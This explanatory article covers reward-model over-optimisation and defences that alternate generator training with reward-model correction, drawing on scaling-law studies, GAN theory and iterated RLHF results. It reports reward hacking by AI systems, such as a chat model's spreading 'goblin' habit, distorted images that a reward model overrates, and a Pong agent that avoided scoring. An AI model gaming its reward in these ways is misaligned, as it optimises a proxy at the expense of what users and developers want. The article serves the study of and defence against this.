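# Alternating generator updates with reward-model refinement as a defence against reward hacking

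## Reward models and why generators over-optimise them

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of a generative model in place of a human judge. Developers use reward models to fine-tune systems that generate text, images or music, because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. The generative model (the *generator*, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning) produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

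The reward model's score only approximates *true quality*, meaning what the developers want from an output. If training goes on long enough, the generator's outputs drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and call the exploitation of the reward model's errors *reward hacking*. One defence is to alternate between training the generator and correcting the reward model on the generator's latest outputs. These methods differ mainly in the source of the corrections, which may be fresh human labels, examples of good work, a second model trained to attack the reward model, or answers that a program can check.

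### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which an annotator picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people compare two outputs far more consistently than they grade single outputs on an absolute scale.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_0$ for prompt $x$ as a function of the gap between their scores $r$:

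$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

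where $y_w$ is the output the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. A pair that the network ranks correctly with a two-point lead adds 0.13 to the loss, and the same pair ranked the wrong way round adds 2.13. Only differences count, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The average also runs over the labelled pairs alone, and for outputs unlike any of those pairs the score is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

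With the reward model in hand, developers train the generator $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For each output of the trained generator, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that generator to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained generator's outputs. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if the generator has not changed. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

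Three optimisers recur in the experiments. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes an output more probable if it scores higher than a second network predicted, and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and instead compares the scores of several outputs for the same prompt. Rejection sampling, or best-of-*n*, draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

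### Scores outside the training data

Developers usually collect the comparisons once, from the starting generator, and fit the reward model before the generator's training begins. Every update then takes the generator's outputs a little further from the ones that people compared. This *distribution shift* is unusually harmful because the reward model's own errors help to set its direction. The generator moves away from outputs that the reward model scores too low, which limits the harm from those errors, but it produces more of the outputs that the reward model scores too high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how optimisation pushes the generator into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

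Reward models make errors partly because they are trained on too little data. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that a flexible function fitted to very limited feedback will assign wrong values to inputs absent from its training data. But Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited labels from the same source might not correct these errors.

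Their starting point is that human preferences generally lie outside the set of functions that the reward model's network can represent. Train the network on unlimited pairs from the starting generator, and it settles on the best available approximation, $\theta^\circ$, where "best" means the lowest average loss on *that generator's* outputs. After some updates the generator produces a different mix of outputs. The approximation with the lowest loss on the new mix, $\theta^*$, is in general a different one, so

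$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^*)$$

and the two sides typically agree only at the first training step. A straight line fitted to a curve behaves in the same way. The best line over one stretch of the curve is a poor guide to the next stretch, and extra data points from the first stretch do nothing to help. Since the scores determine the direction of each generator update, the updates inherit the error, and training may settle on the wrong generator however many comparisons and training steps the developers can afford.

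The argument depends on the assumption that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, it would have the lowest loss on every mix of outputs, and unlimited data from the starting generator would be enough to find it, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. The inequality also doesn't determine how large the damage is.

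Ackermann and colleagues built a two-dimensional toy problem with a bumpy true reward and a reward model of four hidden units, far too small to fit it. The reward model ranked pairs accurately near the starting generator but became less accurate as the generator moved, and the true reward rose at first, then fell. Refitting the reward model around the generator's new position, by reweighting the old comparisons, let the true reward rise again. Three iterations brought it close to the optimum.

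Choosing the score more carefully does not remove the risk in general. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions meets this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. But the theorem covers every possible generator, and a training run passes through only a few, so defences could still work by limiting how much the generator changes or by correcting the reward model during training.

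### Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated judge

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of outputs at many points in training, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a simulation that much later work has copied. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. This *gold reward model* labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and the researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against a proxy, by PPO or by best-of-*n*, and used the gold model only to score the generator's outputs.

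The results are two curves, proxy and gold, plotted against the KL divergence from the starting generator. Both start at zero. The proxy curve rises, and the gold curve rises with it for a time, then peaks and falls. The vertical gap between the curves is the amount by which the proxy overstates the improvement. Training should have stopped at the KL divergence where the gold curve peaks, and any training beyond that point is over-optimisation.

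With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, simple formulas fitted the gold curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ governs how quickly that gain decays. The best-of-*n* formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the best attainable gold score. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it held when they later tested it at 60,000 (about 10 nats).

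They attributed the downturn, and most of $\beta$, to outputs that had moved outside the reward model's training distribution. They reasoned that ordinary noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not make it fall. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which fits the argument from misfit, since a bigger network can more closely match the judge it imitates.

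The specific numbers come from GPT-3-era models and are now dated. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this result could depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisers.

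In this design, the gold reward model is a neural network much like the proxy, so the two may share errors that a person would not make. The simulation also cannot show over-optimisation that comes from the labels themselves, such as when annotators prefer an answer that only looks right. Every later study that uses the design has the same limitations.

Later studies have found the same basic curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train the generator on preference pairs with no separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 as a stand-in for true quality, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

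Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, went back to a question that the 2022 study had left untidy, namely how far one can optimise with a given amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, and the data ran from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Ten times as many labels therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of movement. The experiments, which selected among sampled outputs and did not train a generator, agree with slow growth of this kind: for the smallest proxy the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line. (A plain logarithm did nearly as well, at 99.0%.)

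That is a discouragingly small gain from extra labels, but the theory assumes that the experimenter chooses the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards. Alternation doesn't meet this assumption, because when the outputs of a partly trained generator are labelled, earlier results guide the choice of new pairs. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work.

### Overrated goblins and over-saturated pictures

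In deployed systems, the overrated feature can be very specific. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit that spread through several generations of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, an option for users who wanted a playful style, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward meant to encourage this personality favoured outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

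Nobody had wanted goblins, but they presumably appeared alongside playfulness often enough to be rewarded with it. The habit then showed up in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many examples in the data for a later round of supervised training, and training on model outputs can pass a tic on to the next model. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal", so the case may not involve a learned reward model, but the mechanism is the same.

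Over-optimisation is easy to see in generated images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an image generator, on several rewards in turn. When the reward was HPS, a model fitted to human preferences between images, the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score both rose, while the images matched their prompts less and less well. Colours became vivid and then unrealistically saturated. Limbs appeared twice, tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, and a human body merged with a bear's head. The measurements collapsed shortly after 1,200 training steps.

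To find out why the reward had not penalised these distortions, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one containing visible structural faults. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is close to chance. Of the eight existing reward models they tried, the best reached 68%, and two scored the faulty picture higher in most pairs. The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs, so the figures show a weakness in detecting structural faults, not how good these reward models are in general. The distortions appeared under every reward the team trained on, including a combination of two, whereas the garish colours appeared only with HPS.

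### A reward function that moves

The idea of correcting the reward during training is older than the measurements. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets it out under the heading "Adversarial Reward Functions". The paper describes a learning system as being in an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is typically a static object that cannot respond to a potentially powerful agent. It proposes making the reward function an agent too, one that would look for situations the learner rated highly and a human would rate low. It compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. The checking agent must be more powerful than the agent it checks "in a somewhat subtle sense", which the paper does not explain.

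The same list contains the opposite suggestion, which is to train a reward function in advance and then keep it fixed. This would protect it from an agent that can influence its own reward. The drawback, also noted in the list, is that the reward function can't learn anything further, which may create other vulnerabilities.

A year later Christiano and colleagues built a system in which the reward model kept learning, with three processes running at the same time. An agent learned to play Atari games or control a simulated robot by reinforcement learning on the predicted reward. People compared pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far and passed its new predictions back to the agent.

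To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, the researchers ran a version that gathered all comparisons at the start. Both versions had the same number of labels, supplied by a program that read the true reward. The version with early labels did poorly. In Pong it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies repeated endlessly. The researchers blamed the changing distribution of the agent's behaviour. They said the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximising this part gave bizarre results. The test was severe because the early clips came from an untrained agent moving at random, whereas a language model starts with far more sensible behaviour.

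Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, made a fairer comparison. They trained agents on nine games with a continually updated reward model and up to 6,800 labels, took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Starting with a finished reward model did not help significantly in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agent did much worse, with the predicted reward rising as the game score plummeted. Those frozen models had been corrected throughout the first agent's training, but a second agent that took a different path through the game still found loopholes in them.

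Reward hacking persisted only with frozen feedback. When labelling continued, annotators could mark down an exploit once it became common in the agent's play. Leike, Krueger and colleagues wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that better reward models can in principle stop agents from exploiting a misspecified reward. They treated interference with the process that computes the reward as a separate problem.

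Even with continued labelling, Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Most of their labels came from a program that read the score. When human contractors provided the labels instead, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors had tried to encourage promising behaviour by rewarding steps towards it, which created what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless moves.

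## How the alternating loop works

The Atari experiments ran labelling, reward learning and reinforcement learning side by side. Schemes for language and image models mostly take them in turns, which makes the procedure easier to follow. It begins with a generator, a reward model fitted to some initial data and a set of prompts, and then cycles through these steps:

1. Sample from the generator. Prompts go in, and a batch of fresh outputs comes out.
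2. Obtain correcting information. The batch goes in, and evidence about wrong scores, such as new human labels, comes out.
3. Update the reward model. The old reward model goes in with the new evidence and usually the original comparisons. A refined reward model comes out.
4. Update the generator. The current generator, the refined reward model and more prompts go in, and an updated generator comes out. This step may be a single gradient update or a full training run.
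5. Test the result on a measure that neither side trains on. Outputs for held-out prompts go in, and an estimate of true quality comes out. Developers use it to decide whether to continue, stop or return to an earlier version.
6. Repeat from step 1 with the updated generator and the refined reward model.

One pass through the steps is a round. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a simple version for language models, in which the generator and reward model take turns training for one epoch (a single pass over its data) while the other's parameters stay fixed. GPT-4, in place of human annotators, wrote the "golden" answers used to correct the reward model. The researchers tested the result by scoring outputs with two other reward models and asking both GPT-4 and people to choose the better ones. The human judgements, on 100 queries, are the most independent of these measures,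 because GPT-4 might favour a model trained towards its own answers and both test reward models were trained on a dataset that includes the comparisons used in the loop.

Some schemes skip the third step in most rounds. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrain a human-preference reward model only when generated images score higher on average than reference images, which they treat as a sign of reward hacking.

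Information from outside the loop enters at steps 2 and 5. Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and a reward model that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. They cite URPO, a system in which the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with true quality 1, 2 and 0. Annotators have compared A with B but haven't labelled C, and the reward model extrapolates badly, scoring the three outputs 1, 2 and 3.

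A generator that produces the three outputs equally often has an average score of 2 and an average true quality of 1. Training without a KL penalty moves all of its probability to C, which raises the average score to 3 and lowers the average true quality to 0.

In the first round, the generator produces only C. Comparing two copies of C gives the reward model no information, so the pair must include another output, such as a stored copy of B. The annotator prefers B. The reward model had given that choice a probability of $\sigma(2-3)$, or 27%, so the pair adds 1.31 to the loss, and training lowers C's score relative to B's. Suppose C's score falls to 0 while the old comparisons keep the scores of A and B unchanged. B now has the highest score, so the generator moves to B.

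One comparison was enough because C was the only overrated output. We can add a fourth output, E, with a true quality of 0 and a score of 2.5. (D will stand for the discriminator.) At first C scores higher than E, so E never appears in the samples and nobody corrects its score. Once C's score has dropped, E has the highest score.

| Output | True quality | Initial score | After round 1 | After round 2 |
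|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Generator moves to | | C | E | B |

If every correction is accurate and lasts, the loop needs at most one round for each output that wrongly scores above B. But in a neural reward model, correcting one output's score can change the scores of others. If E resembles C, correcting C may lower E's score too, but it may also raise the score of an output that nobody has checked.

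A KL penalty can save rounds here. Under the penalty, the best generator gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and four equally likely outputs at the start, C gets 47% of the probability and E gets 29%. Both appear in the first batch, so annotators can correct both at once. But the penalty also limits the probability of B, which is only 61% even after both errors are fixed (rewards for C and E at 0).

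### Separating references from generated outputs

Papers often call these loops "adversarial", a word that covers two games with different outcomes. The better-known one comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced as a way to train image generators. A discriminator learns to tell reference examples from the generator's outputs, and the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as reference examples.

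Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of output $x$ among the references and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ its share among the generator's outputs. (The starting generator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the KL penalty is something else.) The discriminator's output $D(x)$ is its estimated probability that $x$ is a reference. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity, and the generator to lower it:

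$$V = \sum_x \Big[p_{\text{ref}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big]$$

Hold the generator fixed. Each output has its own term in the sum, so the best $D(x)$ can be found for one output at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{D(x)} - \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}{1-D(x)} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

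$D^*(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a reference if $x$ is drawn from an equal mix of references and generated outputs. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), identifies this as the Bayes classifier, the most accurate possible classifier for the task. The formula is undefined for an output that neither source produces, because both shares are zero, and any value of $D(x)$ then fits equally well.

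Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ shows what the generator is really minimising:

$$V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{ref}}, p_{\text{gen}})$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their even mixture. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the best possible generator copies the references, including how often each kind occurs. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every input.

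In the worked example, this pull towards copying works against quality. Let the references be half A and half B. While the generator produces only C, $D^*(C) = 0$ and $D^*(A) = D^*(B) = 1$, so the discriminator steers it away from the exploit without anyone labelling C. Once the generator matches the references, $D^*$ is 1/2 for both A and B, and B earns nothing extra for being twice as good. Suppose the generator then moves entirely to B. Now

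$$D^*(B) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad D^*(A) = \frac{1/2}{1/2+0} = 1,$$

and training pushes it back towards A. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 at the even split, 0.22 nats when the generator makes only B and 0.69 when it makes only C. The game therefore prefers an average true quality of 1.5 to one of 2. Output E can also still cause trouble, because neither side has produced it and its score could be anything.

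If the references consisted only of B, there would be no conflict, so the outcome depends heavily on which references the developers choose. In practice, developers can also weaken the incentive to copy by starting from a preference-trained reward model, as Mao and colleagues do, or by keeping the original comparisons in the training data.

Goodfellow and colleagues could train their generator by passing gradients from the discriminator straight into it, since an image is a set of continuous numbers. Text consists of discrete tokens, which block that route. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had already met a similar obstacle with simulated robots, whose physics they could not differentiate through. They turned the discriminator's output into a reward for reinforcement learning. Each iteration samples behaviour from the current policy, takes one gradient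 step on the discriminator using that behaviour and an expert's demonstrations, and then updates the policy by a step of limited KL divergence. (In their notation $D$ is high for the learner's own actions, the reverse of the convention here.)

On the harder simulated robots, the policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on a 3D humanoid, where supervised imitation never exceeded 60%. But it needed about as many interactions with the simulator as training the expert on the true reward had. The policy was also meant only to imitate the expert, so these results are little evidence of whether such a loop can produce something better than its references.

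### Choosing the least flattering scores

The other game needs no discriminator. Many scorings fit any set of preference comparisons about equally well, and the reward model's training picks the one that makes the generator's current outputs look worst. The generator then trains to do as well as it can under that scoring.

In the first version of the example, the data compare only A and B, so any score for C fits. The least flattering choice gives C the lowest allowed score, and the generator moves to B without needing a new label. But the rule would also give C the lowest score if its true quality were 3, and the generator would then miss the best output available. The game also needs a baseline, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary and "worst" has to mean worst relative to some other set of outputs.

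Ho and Ermon describe a similar method from older work on imitation, called apprenticeship learning. The algorithm chooses, from a fixed family, the cost function under which the learner performs worst relative to an expert, and the learner then improves under that function. The method can fail to reproduce the expert if no function in the family explains the expert's behaviour. Similarly, if none of the scorings a reward model is allowed to use comes close to true quality, doing well under the least favourable one guarantees little.

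*Adversarial Preference Optimization* combines the two games. Its reward model widens the gap between golden answers and generated ones, as a discriminator would, but it must also keep fitting the human comparisons. Without the second requirement, the reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences fell from 66.7% to 56.6%, below the 63.0% of a reward model that had never seen the golden answers. In this case, learning to recognise GPT-4's answers was clearly different from learning what people prefer, and the researchers judged the resulting reward model too poor to train a language model on.

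### What convergence theory promises

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that their game ends with a perfect copy of the references if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and each of those updates is a small improvement. The proof treats the generator as a list of probabilities that training can adjust directly. For any fixed discriminator, $V$ is linear in those probabilities, so its maximum over all discriminators is convex and has no local minimum worse than the global one. Ho and Ermon used a related argument to show that their idealised game has a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing alone.

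Real training adjusts network weights, and the objective loses its bowl shape. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed to how well neural networks perform in practice. They also did not train the discriminator to its optimum before each generator update, because that would take too much computation and overfit a finite set of references. In their experiments, they updated the discriminator once for each generator update.

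*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that training can appear successful while the generator's distribution is still far from the target, because a discriminator of limited size may fail to detect the remaining differences. The paper also notes that a stable pair of networks may not exist, just as no single move in rock-paper-scissors is safe against every reply, but it proves that an approximate equilibrium exists for a special class of generators.

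Even when an equilibrium exists, taking turns may never reach it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, demonstrated this with one parameter per side. Every reference is the number 0, and the generator always outputs the number $\theta$. The discriminator is a straight line $\psi x$, with positive values meaning "generated". With very small steps the two parameters change at the rates

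$$\dot\theta = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = \theta f'(\psi\theta),$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the loss. Multiply the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\psi$, and the right-hand sides cancel. So $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ never changes, and the pair circles the solution at $(0,0)$ forever. The discriminator's line is steepest at the moment the generator reaches the correct answer, which drives the generator straight past it.

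With ordinary step sizes, simultaneous updates spiral outwards and alternating updates follow stable cycles. Giving the discriminator a fixed number of extra steps does not help. The assumption of an optimal discriminator fails here because, whenever $\theta$ is not 0, a steeper line always separates the two numbers better. Penalising the discriminator's slope or adding noise to the examples restores convergence if training starts close enough to the solution.

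This kind of instability arises when the references occupy a thin slice of the space of possible outputs, as natural images are thought to do. Text doesn't fit this condition neatly, because a language model gives every text some probability and its outputs therefore formally overlap with any set of references. But the discriminator learns from finite samples, and two samples of long answers will rarely have any text in common.

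Later work has made training more likely to converge for images. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied a loss that scores each generated image against a real one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the real image as the winner, and *Adversarial Preference Optimization* trains on its golden answers in the same way. They proved that training with this loss can fail to converge without a slope penalty, but converges with one if it starts near the equilibrium. They add that the model is highly unlikely to be near the equilibrium early in training.

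In one test on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, training diverged when the discriminator's slope was penalised only on real images, but was stable when it was penalised on generated images too. With both penalties, a generator trained with the paired loss reproduced all 1,000 kinds, while one trained with the original GAN loss reproduced only 693. The original loss lets a generator move all its outputs just across a single boundary between real and generated images, so it can ignore whole categories of the reference data. A reward model that grades outputs in isolation might allow the same shortcut.

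Two results from 2026 suggest that no general fix exists. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding even a local solution to such games, a point where neither side can improve much by a small step, is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows, without relying on that belief, that any method that works by evaluating the objective and its gradient needs, in the worst case, exponentially many evaluations in the number of parameters. For ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds the equivalent point within about $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

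These are worst cases, and a particular reward-model loop may be far easier. The February paper also gives a reason for the difference. Gradient descent on one loss has a quantity that keeps falling, so developers can track progress on the loss curve, but alternating descent and ascent generally has no such quantity. A rising reward-model score may mean only that the generator is temporarily ahead of the reward model, so the loop needs a test that neither the generator nor the reward model is trained on.

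A loop that uses fresh human labels avoids part of this difficulty. The discriminator's score for B changes with how often the generator produces B, whereas an annotator who prefers B to C today should still prefer it next week. The corrections in the table could therefore accumulate, but only if the reward model can fit them all. If the network is too small to fit both corrections, training it to lower E's score might raise C's score again, and the generator could then return to C.

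## Retraining the reward model on the generator's current outputs

The most direct way to correct a reward model is to have annotators compare pairs of the generator's current outputs. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these comparisons in each round and retrain the reward model with the new labels before they train the generator again.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), Bai's team wanted to fix reward models that were unreliable on high-scoring outputs, where comparisons were scarce. A trained generator produces mostly high-scoring outputs, so labelling its samples provides more of these comparisons.

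One advantage of freezing the reward model is that the generator's objective stays fixed. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with PPO's second network, which predicts scores and has to keep learning as the generator changes. Freezing also avoids the cost of new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses a publicly available reward model and collects no new labels for it. Its developers monitor the reward on a separate set of prompts during training. This check can expose a generator that does well only on its training prompts, but because it also relies on reward-model scores, it would miss an exploit that the reward model overrates on both sets of prompts.

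### Fifteen versions of a chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop running in a commercial product. The team at Meta trained the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025.

After each version went live, the team sampled conversations from its traffic and filtered them for privacy and safety. Annotators compared alternative responses by how engaging they were. The team filtered the resulting pairs by differences in length and emoji count, to keep the reward model from simply learning to score those features. It then trained new reward models and used them to train the next chat model.

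The external test was a week-long trial in which randomly chosen users got either the new version or the old one. Of the eight versions released after the public launch, all but Version 12 raised engagement. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored Version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In the trial, the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%, and the measure of how many users engaged barely changed.

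The team concluded that the chat model had overfitted to the kind of traffic used to train the reward model. The team now treats a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning and keeps the reward-model win rate below 65%, with a target of 60%. The next three versions raised engagement again.

Refreshing the reward model for every version did not prevent over-optimisation within a version. The reward model stays fixed between refreshes, so the generator can exploit it in a single round if optimisation is strong enough. The cap on the win rate works like early stopping, but its exact value deserves little weight because it is based on a handful of releases and one clear failure.

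Meta's results also can't show how much refreshing the reward model contributed, because Meta didn't train a version on an out-of-date reward model for comparison. And the loop corrects the reward model towards engagement, which is an imperfect measure of whether a conversation helped the user.

### A controlled test over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues used the simulated-judge design of Gao and colleagues to run the comparison that a product team could not. The generator was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing methods that learn from feedback.

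In each round, the latest generator answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then fitted a new reward model, starting from the same base network each time, and used it to train the generator for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the generator's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran four rounds and used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which got four.

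The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001. At a KL divergence of 200 nats, it subtracts 0.02 points from the generator's reward, and under the Bradley-Terry model a lead of 0.02 points means a 50.5% chance of being preferred. Preventing over-optimisation therefore depended almost entirely on the reward model's accuracy.

Anyone running several rounds has to decide what to carry over from one to the next, and the study compared the options for each decision:

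| Decision | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | The latest round's; all rounds' pooled; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round |
| Reward to optimise | The latest reward model; the mean or minimum of all rounds' scores; one network with averaged weights |
| Starting point for the generator | The original generator; the last trained one; a point in between |

The "point in between" interpolates the network's weights. If $\phi_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ and $\phi_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$ are the generator's weights before and after the previous round of training, the next round starts from

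$$\phi_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\phi_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\phi_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta = 1$ means carrying on from the last trained generator. Whatever the starting point, the pairs for labelling always come from the last trained generator. A generator that restarts from the original weights therefore still benefits from labels on its predecessor's exploits.

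Pooling the labels from every round gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling labels from all rounds did slightly better than using only the latest ones. Beyond about 200 nats, the single-round baseline's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round generators trained on any of the three label sets stayed above zero. All of these runs restarted from the original generator and used only the latest reward model. Combining the reward models of successive rounds did not beat pooling the labels.

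The worked example suggests one reason to keep old labels. Annotators mark down output C in the first round and output E in the second. If the second reward model starts from the base network and trains only on the second round's pairs, it no longer has any labels that lower C's score, and a generator starting afresh may learn to produce C again.

Wolf and colleagues' simpler explanation is that more data makes a better reward model. By the fourth round the pooled set contained 4,000 comparisons, against 1,000 for the baseline. Recent labels do seem to help regardless of their number, because the reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. But that configuration had only four seeds. The study also lacks a run with 4,000 comparisons collected from the original generator at the outset, which would show how much of pooling's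 advantage comes from spreading the labelling over several rounds.

The baseline may also have been unusually weak. It used 1,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues found that their reward models needed roughly 2,000 to beat chance clearly. Their models and prompts were different, so the threshold may not apply here, but the first reward model was probably poor. A developer who starts with 100,000 labels should expect a smaller improvement from the second round.

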